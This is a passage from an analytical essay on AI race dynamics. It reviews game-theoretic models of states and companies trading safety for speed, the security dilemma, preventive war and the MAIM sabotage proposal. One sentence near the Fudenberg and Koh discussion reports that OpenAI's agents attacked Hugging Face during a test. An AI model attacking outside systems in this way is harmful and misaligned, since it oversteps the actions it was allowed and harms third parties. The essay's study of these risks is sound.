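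Decisiveness also affects whether states should reveal their capabilities. If they do, they may learn that they are far apart, and so compete less, or that they are close, and so cut safety to win. In one numerical example, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that openness is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness is above about 6 and safer below that.

Their historical examples include both effects. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American officials could not check, and the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Reliable information might have prevented that race. But information sped up the race to launch a satellite. The launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed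 that the race was close, and the United States, which had not been hurrying, launched its own satellite within four months. These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, since Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one for each combination of secrecy and distance.

If Aschenbrenner's prediction about automated AI research is right, the race would be very decisive. That is the main argument for caring who leads, but it is also a reason to expect competitors to be careless about safety. Even if the prediction is wrong, competitors who believe it will act as if the race were decisive.

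### When the laggard takes the greater risks

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a longer lead makes the leader safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a longer lead can also make the race more dangerous. In its model, two states gradually learn about a technology and decide in each period whether to deploy it or wait. A state that deploys can choose the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one it understands better. A state that is behind can still win by deploying early.

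If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too crude to give it much chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger rises only if it catches up. If enmity is high and its cruder technology works fairly well, the laggard gambles on it. Catching up then lowers the danger, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. Under high enmity, the danger is therefore greatest when the laggard is behind but still has a real chance of winning.

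Chinese developers are six to eight months behind the American frontier, so they look more like a laggard that can still hope to catch up than one that can't. A somewhat longer American lead might therefore not make China more careful, although a very long one might make it give up. Their position also makes it harder to interpret how few safety tests Chinese companies publish, since a company that is behind has less time for testing, whatever its values. Some of the difference between Chinese and American companies' conduct might come from their positions in the race and reverse if they traded places.

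A laboratory experiment offers some evidence that people behave differently when they are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired about 340 people, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved the player a step and a half and earned a higher payoff in that round. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending in each round.

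The predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance failed. Players chose safety no more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In an analysis planned only afterwards, the opponent's behaviour mattered most. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the opponent had made one. Players who were ahead took fewer risks in some circumstances, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

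This is evidence, though not strong evidence, that the greater risk lies in how the race is structured. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test how people act when a disaster would harm everyone. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more unsafe choices later, which may reflect differences in character that the test of risk appetite missed.

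Better safety research doesn't always help either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* explains that a state may respond to a safer technology by deploying a more powerful version that it would otherwise have held back. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, Stafford and colleagues find that the overall risk of disaster jumps when the risk of each full-power deployment falls from just above 17% to just below it, because both states then deploy at full power throughout the race. Larger improvements do reduce the overall risk. Higher enmity makes this outcome less likely, since rivals who are desperate to win would deploy the dangerous version anyway.

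### Enmity depends on who the rival is

In all these models of states, more enmity never makes a race safer and often makes it more dangerous. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity comes from the stakes of the race and the rivalry between the competitors. Losing a race for a slightly better fighter jet does little harm, so few states would risk a disaster to win it. The United States took risks to beat Nazi Germany to the atomic bomb that it probably would not have taken against Britain. Stafford and colleagues similarly expect that Russia might give up safety to beat the United States to a new weapon but that Britain would not.

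Enmity therefore makes identity part of the race's structure, because it is a belief about who the rival is and what it would do with victory. The identity claim is an argument for holding that belief strongly, so believing the claim adds to the risk that the race produces. If believing it raises a team's enmity from 0.4 to 1, with nothing else about either team changed, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can keep a safety of only 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

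*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this is already happening, and that talk of an arms race with China serves to justify dropping long-established safety standards for military and other dangerous systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who consider falling behind unacceptable could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, a competitor whose enmity is only slightly above 0.1, far from extreme hostility, would accept a 10% risk of disaster rather than let a perfectly safe rival win.

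It also matters which team feels the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams feel the same enmity, but the derivation of D/e uses only the second team's. The leader has to cut safety because the second team fears the leader's victory. If the United States leads, Beijing's fear of an American victory limits how cautious the United States can be. American officials and executives add to that fear when they promise to use their lead to set the terms for everyone else. Where luck can decide the race, the leader's own enmity matters too, because the leader can no longer count on winning.

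The identity camp can also draw a good argument from the formula. The leader's safety rises with its lead, so doubling the lead reduces the danger as much as halving enmity. That supports Aschenbrenner's view that a leader far ahead can be careful. But a lead has this effect whoever holds it, and some ways of extending it also raise enmity. If chip controls doubled a lead from 0.2 to 0.4 and also doubled the rival's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection, that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

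If a rival would use its victory to enslave everyone else, high enmity is justified, and a team may be right to accept some risk of disaster to prevent that victory. The models count only the chance of disaster, so a safe victory for a tyrant counts as a good outcome in them. They do show that exaggerating a rival's wickedness raises that chance. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Sharing the winner's gains, as a company would under a windfall clause, could also make losing easier to bear.

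### What like-minded teams leave out

Armstrong and colleagues let teams differ only in capability, which assumes away much of what the identity claim asserts. Their teams are all equally good at safety work, so each gets the same protection for the speed it gives up. The teams also care equally about avoiding a disaster and would treat the losers the same way after a safe victory. The model can therefore show that a disaster doesn't require bad values, but not that values make little difference.

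Emery-Xu and colleagues relax one of these assumptions by letting some states mind a disaster less than others. They suggest that autocracies may mind less, since democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. A state that minds disaster less takes more risks, and its rival responds by lowering its own safety. We can only guess how much any government would mind an AI disaster, and the evidence about casualties in war is loosely related at best.

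The formula of Armstrong and colleagues can be changed so that the second team values a disaster at 0.2 instead of 0, while its enmity, e, stays at 0.4. The second team is then more willing to take risks, and the most safety the leader can keep is D(1 − 0.2)/e. With a lead, D, of 0.2, that is 0.4 instead of 0.5. In this version of the race, replacing the leader with a team that cares more about safety would not help, because the limit depends on who the second team is.

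That conclusion depends on the leader being able to win only by staying ahead. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down as well. Gan finds a smaller effect. When one company alone adopts the coordinated pace, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less protection than it would from a rule that bound them all. Gan also summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies can adjust their speed as the race goes on.

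The assumption that safety work always slows a company down may also be too pessimistic. Customers want AI systems that follow instructions reliably, so safety work that improves reliability can bring in money. A company gains less by cutting this work than by cutting tests for rare disasters, which customers never see. The models describe tests for rare disasters better, and a company's own willingness to make sacrifices for safety would matter most there.

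## When rivals would slow down together

In the simplest race models, each competitor decides once how careful to be and cannot react to the others. Real competitors watch each other for years, and any of them could offer to slow down if the others do. Whether such an offer can work depends on whether each competitor would still rather race if it knew its rival was going to slow down. If so, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to slow down is unlikely to hold unless somebody enforces it. If each would rather slow down too, they are in a stag hunt and mainly need assurance that the others will do the same.

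### One number apart

Both tables show the payoff to one of two equally placed rivals. The prisoner's dilemma numbers come from *Against racing to AGI*, where they illustrate the usual case for racing.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival goes slow | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Each side does better by racing, by 1 if its rival goes slow and by 2 if its rival races. Both therefore race whatever they expect the other to do, and each ends up with 2 when it could have had 3 if both had gone slow.

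| Stag hunt | Rival goes slow | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 2 |

Only the payoff for racing alone has changed, from 4 to 2. This game is called the stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while any of them can catch a rabbit alone. Each side now does best by going slow if its rival goes slow, and still does best by racing if its rival races. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and both sides prefer the slow one. They may still end up racing, because with these payoffs going slow is the better choice only if the chance that the rival will do the same is above two thirds. A side that puts that chance at one half will race.

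*Against racing to AGI* revises its own payoff table. It lowers the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant choice. That is true only in a narrow sense, because racing is still as good as slowing down if the rival slows down, and better if the rival races. A competitor with the slightest doubt that its rival will slow down would therefore race. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) varies the equivalent of the payoff for racing alone, uses the same values for the other three, and puts the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt at 3. The game becomes a stag hunt only if competitors prefer a joint slowdown to racing alone.

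### Which game AI competition resembles

The economist Kaushik Basu, formerly of the World Bank, applies the prisoner's dilemma to AI companies. He argues that if each company acts alone and in its own interest, everyone may get the worst outcome, so the industry needs coordination. He sees the same problem between countries, because China could surge ahead if the United States held back.

However, Basu thinks the United States has no reason to race, even without an agreement. The usual conclusion from a prisoner's dilemma is that a country should race if its rival refuses to slow down, which assumes that winning alone would be the best outcome. Basu points out that the only use of atomic bombs in war came while one country had a monopoly on them, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

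*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline programme and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Both tend to choose the faster one when the benefits of being first exceed the risks they perceive. When the perceived risks exceed the benefits, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable.

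Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that competition between the United States and China is closer to a stag hunt than a race. In a race, they say, only one competitor can get what they all want. AI models are different, since anyone can run the ones DeepSeek publishes, and one user's copy takes nothing from another's. Both countries also gain from trade and from avoiding mistakes, such as escalating because one overestimates the threat from the other.

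This shows that cooperation has benefits, but not what a government would do if it thought it could win outright. Although two rivals can share a model, they cannot both have a decisive advantage over each other. A stronger reason to expect a stag hunt is that a loss of control would hurt the winner too. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives great weight to that danger in calling the contest between states a trust dilemma.

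Some leaders of AI companies say they have stag-hunt preferences. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Amodei agreed. Such statements don't commit the companies to anything, so what they do under pressure is better evidence of their preferences.

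### Racing without being in a race

Katja Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what competitors are doing from what is in their interest. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their effort doesn't make it a chess tournament, and their strategy is a mistake. Similarly, many people may be building AI as fast as they can although going fast is not their best move, even for selfish ends.

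Grace's title refers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and no one can learn which by watching other cities pull theirs in. In an earlier Time article, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. One person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

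The distinction matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss coordination as hopeless. Both arguments hold only if the incentives are those of a race, and everyone hurrying doesn't prove that they are. Other people's hurry still matters, though, because in a stag hunt the best response to a rival that races is to race too. A mistaken belief that everyone is in a race can therefore make itself true. Grace claims only that AI is not *clearly* an arms race. She writes that the answer depends on factors such as how much going slower improves safety, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger grows when one more competitor speeds up.

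A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out how large the danger must be. If nobody builds superintelligent AI, each side gets 0. A side that builds it alone gets a gain W if it succeeds and a loss D if it causes a disaster, which happens with probability p. It would rather hold back alongside its rival if pD is greater than (1 − p)W, or

p > W/(W + D).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, according to the post. One reader objected that a decision-maker who hopes AI will save him from dying of old age may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold.

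The formula doesn't include how bad losing would be, because neither side loses if both hold back. But the worse losing would be, the more each side must trust the other before holding back. Suppose that the chance of disaster is 20%, that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that each side has an even chance of winning if both build. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing is five times as bad, the figure is 71%. Greater enmity makes losing worse, so it makes cooperation harder even though the game is still a stag hunt.

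### Two companies and a moving safety threshold

In these games, each side chooses only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that respond to each other continuously, and ask when the companies would slow to a safe pace without a government making them.

Each company chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than full speed. A disaster, which would permanently end both companies' profits, can happen only when the more capable company is above the safety threshold. The chance of a disaster per unit of time is called the hazard. If the company pauses above the threshold, the danger lasts until safety knowledge catches up.

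A company's profit grows at rate a with its own capability and shrinks at rate b with its rival's. Since a is larger than b, both earn more if they advance together. They also discount future profits at rate r. In this model, pacing means that both advance at speed g along the safety threshold. For each unit of current profit, pacing together is worth

1/(r − g(a − b)).

Racing together makes profits grow faster but exposes them to the hazard, h. If the hazard is constant above the threshold, racing is worth

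1/(r − (a − b) + h).

With a = 2, b = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3, pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.40, and racing is worth 1/(2 + h). In the table, an outcome is stable if it results from plans where neither company could do better by changing only its own plan, whatever position the two were in.

| Hazard | Racing together | Pacing together | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
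| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.40 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing, but not racing in every position |

The cutoffs here are (1 − g)(a − b) = 0.5 and (1 − g)a = 1. The discount rate is so high that a unit of time must be long. If it is ten years, the companies value a profit one year away at about a quarter less than the same profit today, and the cutoffs are roughly a 5% and a 10% chance of disaster a year.

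Below the lower cutoff, the companies earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so their situation is what game theorists call Deadlock rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Fernández Domingos and Han used a Deadlock game for each round of their experiment. Two players who always chose safety could expect 59 points in total. Two who never did could expect 61 when the maximum risk of a setback was 10%, but only 27 when it was 60%. When the danger to the companies is small, they have no reason to make an agreement, even if the danger to everyone else is large. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profits, and would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to the public.

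Above the upper cutoff, a company that is ahead has a reason to wait. If it holds at the safety threshold while its rival races to catch up, there is no danger until the rival arrives. If this could continue indefinitely, waiting would be worth 1/(r + b − ga), or 0.33. Even a short wait is better than racing when racing is worth 0.31, but not when racing is worth 0.37. So at a hazard of 1.2, racing in every position is no longer the best reply to a rival that does the same.

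### The same companies, two outcomes

At a hazard of 0.7, both companies prefer pacing. Neither can gain by breaking away, because its rival would notice at once and race too, leaving it with a payoff of about 0.37 instead of 0.40. But if each expects the other to race whatever happens, each does best by racing too. Pacing along the threshold carries no risk of disaster. Racing has an even chance of causing a disaster within one unit of time, and is certain to cause one if it continues forever.

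This middle range is the best support in any of the models for the claim that the greatest risk lies in how the competition is structured. The same companies, with the same aims and facing the same danger, can reach either a good outcome or a bad one, so their character cannot explain which they get. The outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do, and rules, inspections or public commitments can change those expectations. This result holds only for hazards between the two cutoffs, and nobody knows whether the real hazard is there.

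A company that starts ahead must also accept losing its lead. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with the same values of a, b, g and r, except that the hazard grows with the distance above the threshold. The leader begins at the threshold, 0.1 ahead of its rival. In the pacing equilibrium it stays there while the rival catches up, and both then pace safely for good. But if the leader expects the rival to keep racing after drawing level, racing at once is worth about 1.5% more to it than holding back (0.3448 against 0.3396), so its choice depends on what it thinks the rival will do later. Amodei hopes that democracies can slow down and stay ahead, whereas in this equilibrium the leader gets safety by letting its rival draw level.

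The companies may also start too late. If two equally advanced companies are already above the threshold, they would have to pause and bear the hazard until safety catches up. With a constant hazard of 0.7, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that they would pause only if the wait were shorter than about 0.07 units of time, or eight months on the ten-year scale, and would otherwise race on. With a hazard of 1.2, they would be willing to wait up to about 22 months. Anyone who thinks today's systems are already well ahead of safety research should find this the most worrying part of the model.

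### Capabilities that rivals cannot see

Pacing at a hazard of 0.7 is stable because each company sees immediately if the other speeds up. In practice, companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay, L, between building a model and deploying it. Only deployment reveals the model, brings in profit and creates danger. A company that secretly switches to full speed gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead because the rival cannot go faster than full speed.

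A company gains more by cheating when the delay is longer. With the same numbers, pacing still works with a delay of up to about 0.09 units of time at a hazard of 0.6, 0.20 at 0.7 and 0.35 at 0.8. At a hazard of exactly 0.5, any delay makes pacing fail, while at 1 or above, pacing works however long the delay. Secrecy undermines pacing most when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile.

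Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies, such as staff from the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay. That is a good argument for the first step of Amodei's September plan. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, revealing capabilities could make a race more dangerous, but the teams in that model could not base their caution on a rival's. Openness helps more when competitors can respond to what they learn, but it doesn't guarantee a slowdown, because they could still all race however short the delay.

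The assumption that a hidden model creates no danger is hard to accept, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while working for a customer. If internal models are dangerous too, rivals need inspectors to find the danger as well as to catch cheating.

### How far the assumptions hold

Fudenberg and Koh model two companies, but about ten are now at or near the frontier. *Racing to Ruin* extends one of its results to more companies, provided that each sees immediately when another stops. Expectations are harder to coordinate in a larger group. If each of nine rivals were independently 90% likely to keep to a slow pace, the chance that all nine did would be 39%.

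The companies in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it moves. Real developers have no threshold that clear, so two could sincerely disagree about whether a new system has crossed it. Each might then see the other's honest judgement as cheating.

The speed of safety research probably also depends on what the companies do. If more money for safety research raised g from 0.5 to 0.8, the lower cutoff would fall to 0.2, and pacing would become stable even at a hazard of 0.3. But *Against racing to AGI* considers the argument that researchers need more capable systems to learn how to make them safe. If pacing slowed safety research enough to lower g to 0.25, the lower cutoff would rise to 0.75, and pacing would no longer be stable at a hazard of 0.7.

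Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that their results might also apply to the United States and China. One feature of the model makes this doubtful. Raising b, the harm that a rival's progress does, from 1 to 1.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25, so companies that hurt each other more find it easier to pace. This happens because progress by both then largely cancels out, which makes racing together less attractive. In models where one side wins, greater enmity makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh's model may fit two companies that share a market for years, but it does not fit a government that expects whichever side arrives first to dominate the other.

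### A rival that sees little danger

All the results so far assume that the competitors agree about the danger. Suppose one company puts the hazard at 0.7 and the other at 0.3. The less worried company thinks racing is worth 0.43 and pacing 0.40, so it races whatever its rival does. The more worried company would prefer to pace, but its best reply to a rival that always races is to race too. One doubter is enough to make both race, and a company that would rather pace cannot change this by going first.

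States can also end up racing when only one of them would join a pause. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that either pause or race, where racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. They leave differing beliefs for future work, but their formulas allow each state to have its own view of how bad losing control would be. In a winner-take-all contest between equally capable states, with luck playing a small part, a state will join a pause if it thinks losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It will pause alone only if that figure is at least about 8.9. If one state puts the figure at 1 and the other at 5, both race, because the first won't join a pause and the second won't pause alone.

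Rivals that agree about the danger may still act differently if one is behind. With a lead of 0.2 in the same model, the leader will pause even against a racing rival if losing control is at least 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard will join the pause only if losing control is at least 3.6 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

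More often, a competitor won't know what its rival believes. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which stopping is permanent and each company suspects that the other will never stop. They call such a rival "crazy", but one that saw no danger would act the same way. In their numerical example, stopping together is worth 10, racing for ever is worth about 1.2, and stopping while the rival never does is worth about 0.7. A company that stops has little to lose and much to gain, so it needs little trust that its rival is willing to stop too. If news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average, racing for ever is the only equilibrium when the chance that the rival is willing to stop is below about 9%. Between 9% and about 17%, the companies may either stop at once or race for ever. Above 17%, two companies that are both willing to stop become less likely to race for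 ever as that chance rises.

Faster news can do harm here, because each company is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. When trust is fairly low, speeding up the news at first eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop at once, and stopping becomes attractive again only when the news is much faster. The example also assumes a disaster rate ten times the discount rate, and stopping would require more trust if the danger were smaller.

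Trust cannot help if the rival really is unwilling to stop. A competitor's beliefs about the danger would stay with it if the competitors traded places, so they are part of its identity rather than the structure of the competition. That gives some support to the claim that identity matters, but not to its usual form, which is about who leads. The competitor that matters most is the least worried one able to reach the frontier, whether or not it leads. Evidence of danger that it accepts might change its mind, but keeping a careful company in front doesn't.

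## Whether peace depends on the character of states or on their situation

Scholars of war have long disagreed about whether wars come from bad rulers and bad governments or from the circumstances in which all governments must act. Kenneth Waltz sorted their answers in *Man, the State, and War* (1959). Some writers blamed human nature and the ambitions of particular leaders. Others blamed how states are organised internally, and expected peace once every state was a democracy or, in the Marxist version, socialist. Waltz thought both groups had neglected the system between states. No authority stands above governments to protect them, so each has to look after itself, and none can be sure what the others will do with their strength.

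The identity claim belongs with explanations of war based on leaders and governments, and the structure claim belongs with Waltz's explanation based on the international system. But Waltz did not think the system could explain any particular war by itself. He argued that wars can happen because nothing prevents them, while leaders and governments supply the reasons for fighting. His account also leaves a gap, because states have lacked a common authority through long periods of peace as well as terrible wars, so its absence cannot explain why some rivals fight and others don't.

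### Attack, defence and telling them apart

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis asked why the steps one state takes to protect itself sometimes frighten its neighbours into arming and sometimes do not. He thought it depended on two conditions that do change: whether attack has the advantage over defence, and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Together these give four cases.

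| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and may strike first | A security dilemma, but peaceful rivals can both be fairly safe |
| Weapons can be told apart | No security dilemma, but aggression can pay; an aggressor's purchases give warning | Doubly stable: peaceful states can protect themselves and show that they are peaceful |

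Governments' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter as much as the truth. In 1914, Europe's general staffs were convinced that attack had the advantage, so they hurried to mobilise before their enemies did, but defence soon proved stronger in the trenches.

Many of the feared effects of advanced AI would put it in the doubly dangerous case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, an October 2026 paper by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, collects several of them. AI might expose hidden missiles, help attackers invent biological weapons, or make possible an impenetrable missile shield. A state with such a shield could attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals would have good reason to see the shield as a threat, even though it sounds defensive.

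A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how much depends on the ability to strike back. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and I the cost of the strike itself. Striking pays only if victory is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

If a strike does the attacker 1 unit of harm and retaliation would do 100, an attacker with a 10% chance of disarming the enemy expects to gain from striking only if victory is worth more than 910 units. If AI raised that chance to 90%, a victory worth just over 12 would be enough.

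Some people doubt that AI will do this. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that nuclear states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligent system would struggle to defeat. Others think spies would soon copy any breakthrough. If they are right, defence keeps the advantage and the danger is much smaller, though a government that wrongly thought its missiles were vulnerable might still be quick to fire them.

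It is also hard to tell what an AI system is for. Katzke and Futerman concede that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly impossible to separate. They think a project to build superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task) would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. Such a project may no longer stand out if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to do it with less compute. Detecting a rival's project also wouldn't show whether the rival meant to attack anyone with it.

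Some writers therefore want developers to concentrate on AI that helps defenders. If that worked, it would move AI towards the safer side of Jervis's table whoever was leading, but nobody has yet shown how far developers can steer it in that direction.

### Attacking before it is too late

A state that expects a rival to overtake it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Scholars call this preventive war, and it doesn't require either side to be unusually aggressive or misinformed. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that states can fight because a rising power cannot commit itself to being generous later.

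Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. If both have an even chance of winning, fighting now is worth 40 to each. One of them is about to gain a technology that will raise its chance of winning to 90%. A war would then be worth 80 to it, so it would refuse any settlement that left its rival more than 20. The rival does better by fighting now. Both would prefer a peaceful split of, say, 55 to 45, but the rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep to the split once it is stronger.

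In this example, a state attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the chance falls by 40 percentage points and the losses total 20. If each side would lose 50 or more in a nuclear war, the combined losses would be at least 100, and no fall could exceed that. Preventive war between nuclear powers therefore becomes much more likely if one of them thinks the fighting can be kept small.

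Katzke and Futerman take up that possibility in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they turn the argument for racing against itself. They accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions they think it needs:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers.
2. States understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

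On those assumptions, China or Russia should see an American project as a threat to its existence. Either might judge that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, with cyber weapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, was less dangerous than letting the project finish. Katzke and Futerman also cite a series of war games about AI races in which states that had fallen behind regularly started direct military conflicts. The games show that informed people can decide to attack, but they are weak evidence of how often a government would, because players don't have to live with the consequences.

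They see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might keep the project secret, which is unlikely given the electricity, buildings and people involved. Or its rivals might think they could still win, which requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem either, because the United States loses its lead if spies can steal the results, and rivals have more reason to attack if they can't.

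One of their examples shows how the risk of war could change a government's decision. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it instead, which Washington considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival goes ahead. The example leaves out war, but if going ahead also carried more than about an 11% risk of a war equally bad for the United States, holding back would be safer.

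This argument is strong against someone who fully believes both assumptions. It is much weaker against someone who wants a general technological lead and doubts that superintelligence would overturn nuclear deterrence, as Katzke and Futerman acknowledge. Their reasoning does raise a problem for Anthropic's plan to extend the American lead to between one and two years. A rival six months behind can hope to catch up, but a longer lead could end that hope and give the rival more reason to consider force.

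The October 2026 paper relies on weaker assumptions. Rendall and colleagues assume that AI may overtake people within a few decades or sooner, that unsafe AI is quicker to build than safe AI, and that governments may come to believe the first to build superintelligence could dominate the others. That belief is enough to start a security dilemma, even if it is false. A race then brings the risks of losing it, of war and of losing control of the AI. War could also start without a deliberate preventive attack, because automated weapons leave less time to think in a crisis and might tempt a weaker state to automate its launch decisions. AI is also much harder to count than missiles, so each side could enter a war expecting to win.

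Rendall and colleagues are fairly cautious about predicting a preventive attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the project, and a government risking nuclear war over data centers is hard to imagine. They think the danger would grow if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already the most likely place for a war between China and the United States.

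Burdette and Demelash (2025) worked through three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from getting one. If they are right, the leading state needs to be watched at least as closely as those behind it.

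Cold War history fits both findings. Some Americans urged an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build many bombs, and in 1963 the Kennedy administration considered destroying China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about it. In both cases, the people who wanted to protect a monopoly or a small nuclear club were on the stronger side, but the United States decided not to attack. Since it held back even over a weapon it had already used, a government would probably need a great deal of persuading to attack a nuclear power over a technology that nobody has yet built.

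### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states will try to stop a rival's bid for superintelligence whatever anyone recommends, and they want those attempts to be less chaotic. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which each state threatens to sabotage any project that would give another state dominance. States would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and could escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people.

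MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter each other because each could retaliate after an attack, but MAIM works by prevention. It would also supply a restraint that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds missing from AI races. A worse nuclear war makes a first strike less attractive, but in the paper's model a worse AI disaster doesn't make a company or state less willing to deploy, because the rival may cause the disaster anyway. Sabotage would threaten a racer with a loss that depends on its own choice.

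MAIM applies the structure claim almost purely, since it would restrain an American project just as it would a Chinese one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) remark in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia.

The most basic doubt is whether a threatened state would be deterred at all. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out that a state loses its project whether it stops or carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose a state gains 10 by winning and loses 1 if its attempt is sabotaged. Trying is then worthwhile whenever the sabotage has more than about a 9% chance of failing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that each round of sabotage would be harsher than the last and that protecting the project would be expensive. Both would strengthen deterrence. If the state lost 5 from a failed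 attempt, trying would be worthwhile only when the sabotage had more than about a 33% chance of failing. But the harsher steps are also the ones most likely to start a war.

Speed is another problem. David Abecassis, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's critique *Refining MAIM*, thinks an intelligence recursion might finish in days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that states could agree on earlier warning lines if it proved faster. Nobody can check either estimate in advance, and a state that feared the shorter one would want to act early, on poor information.

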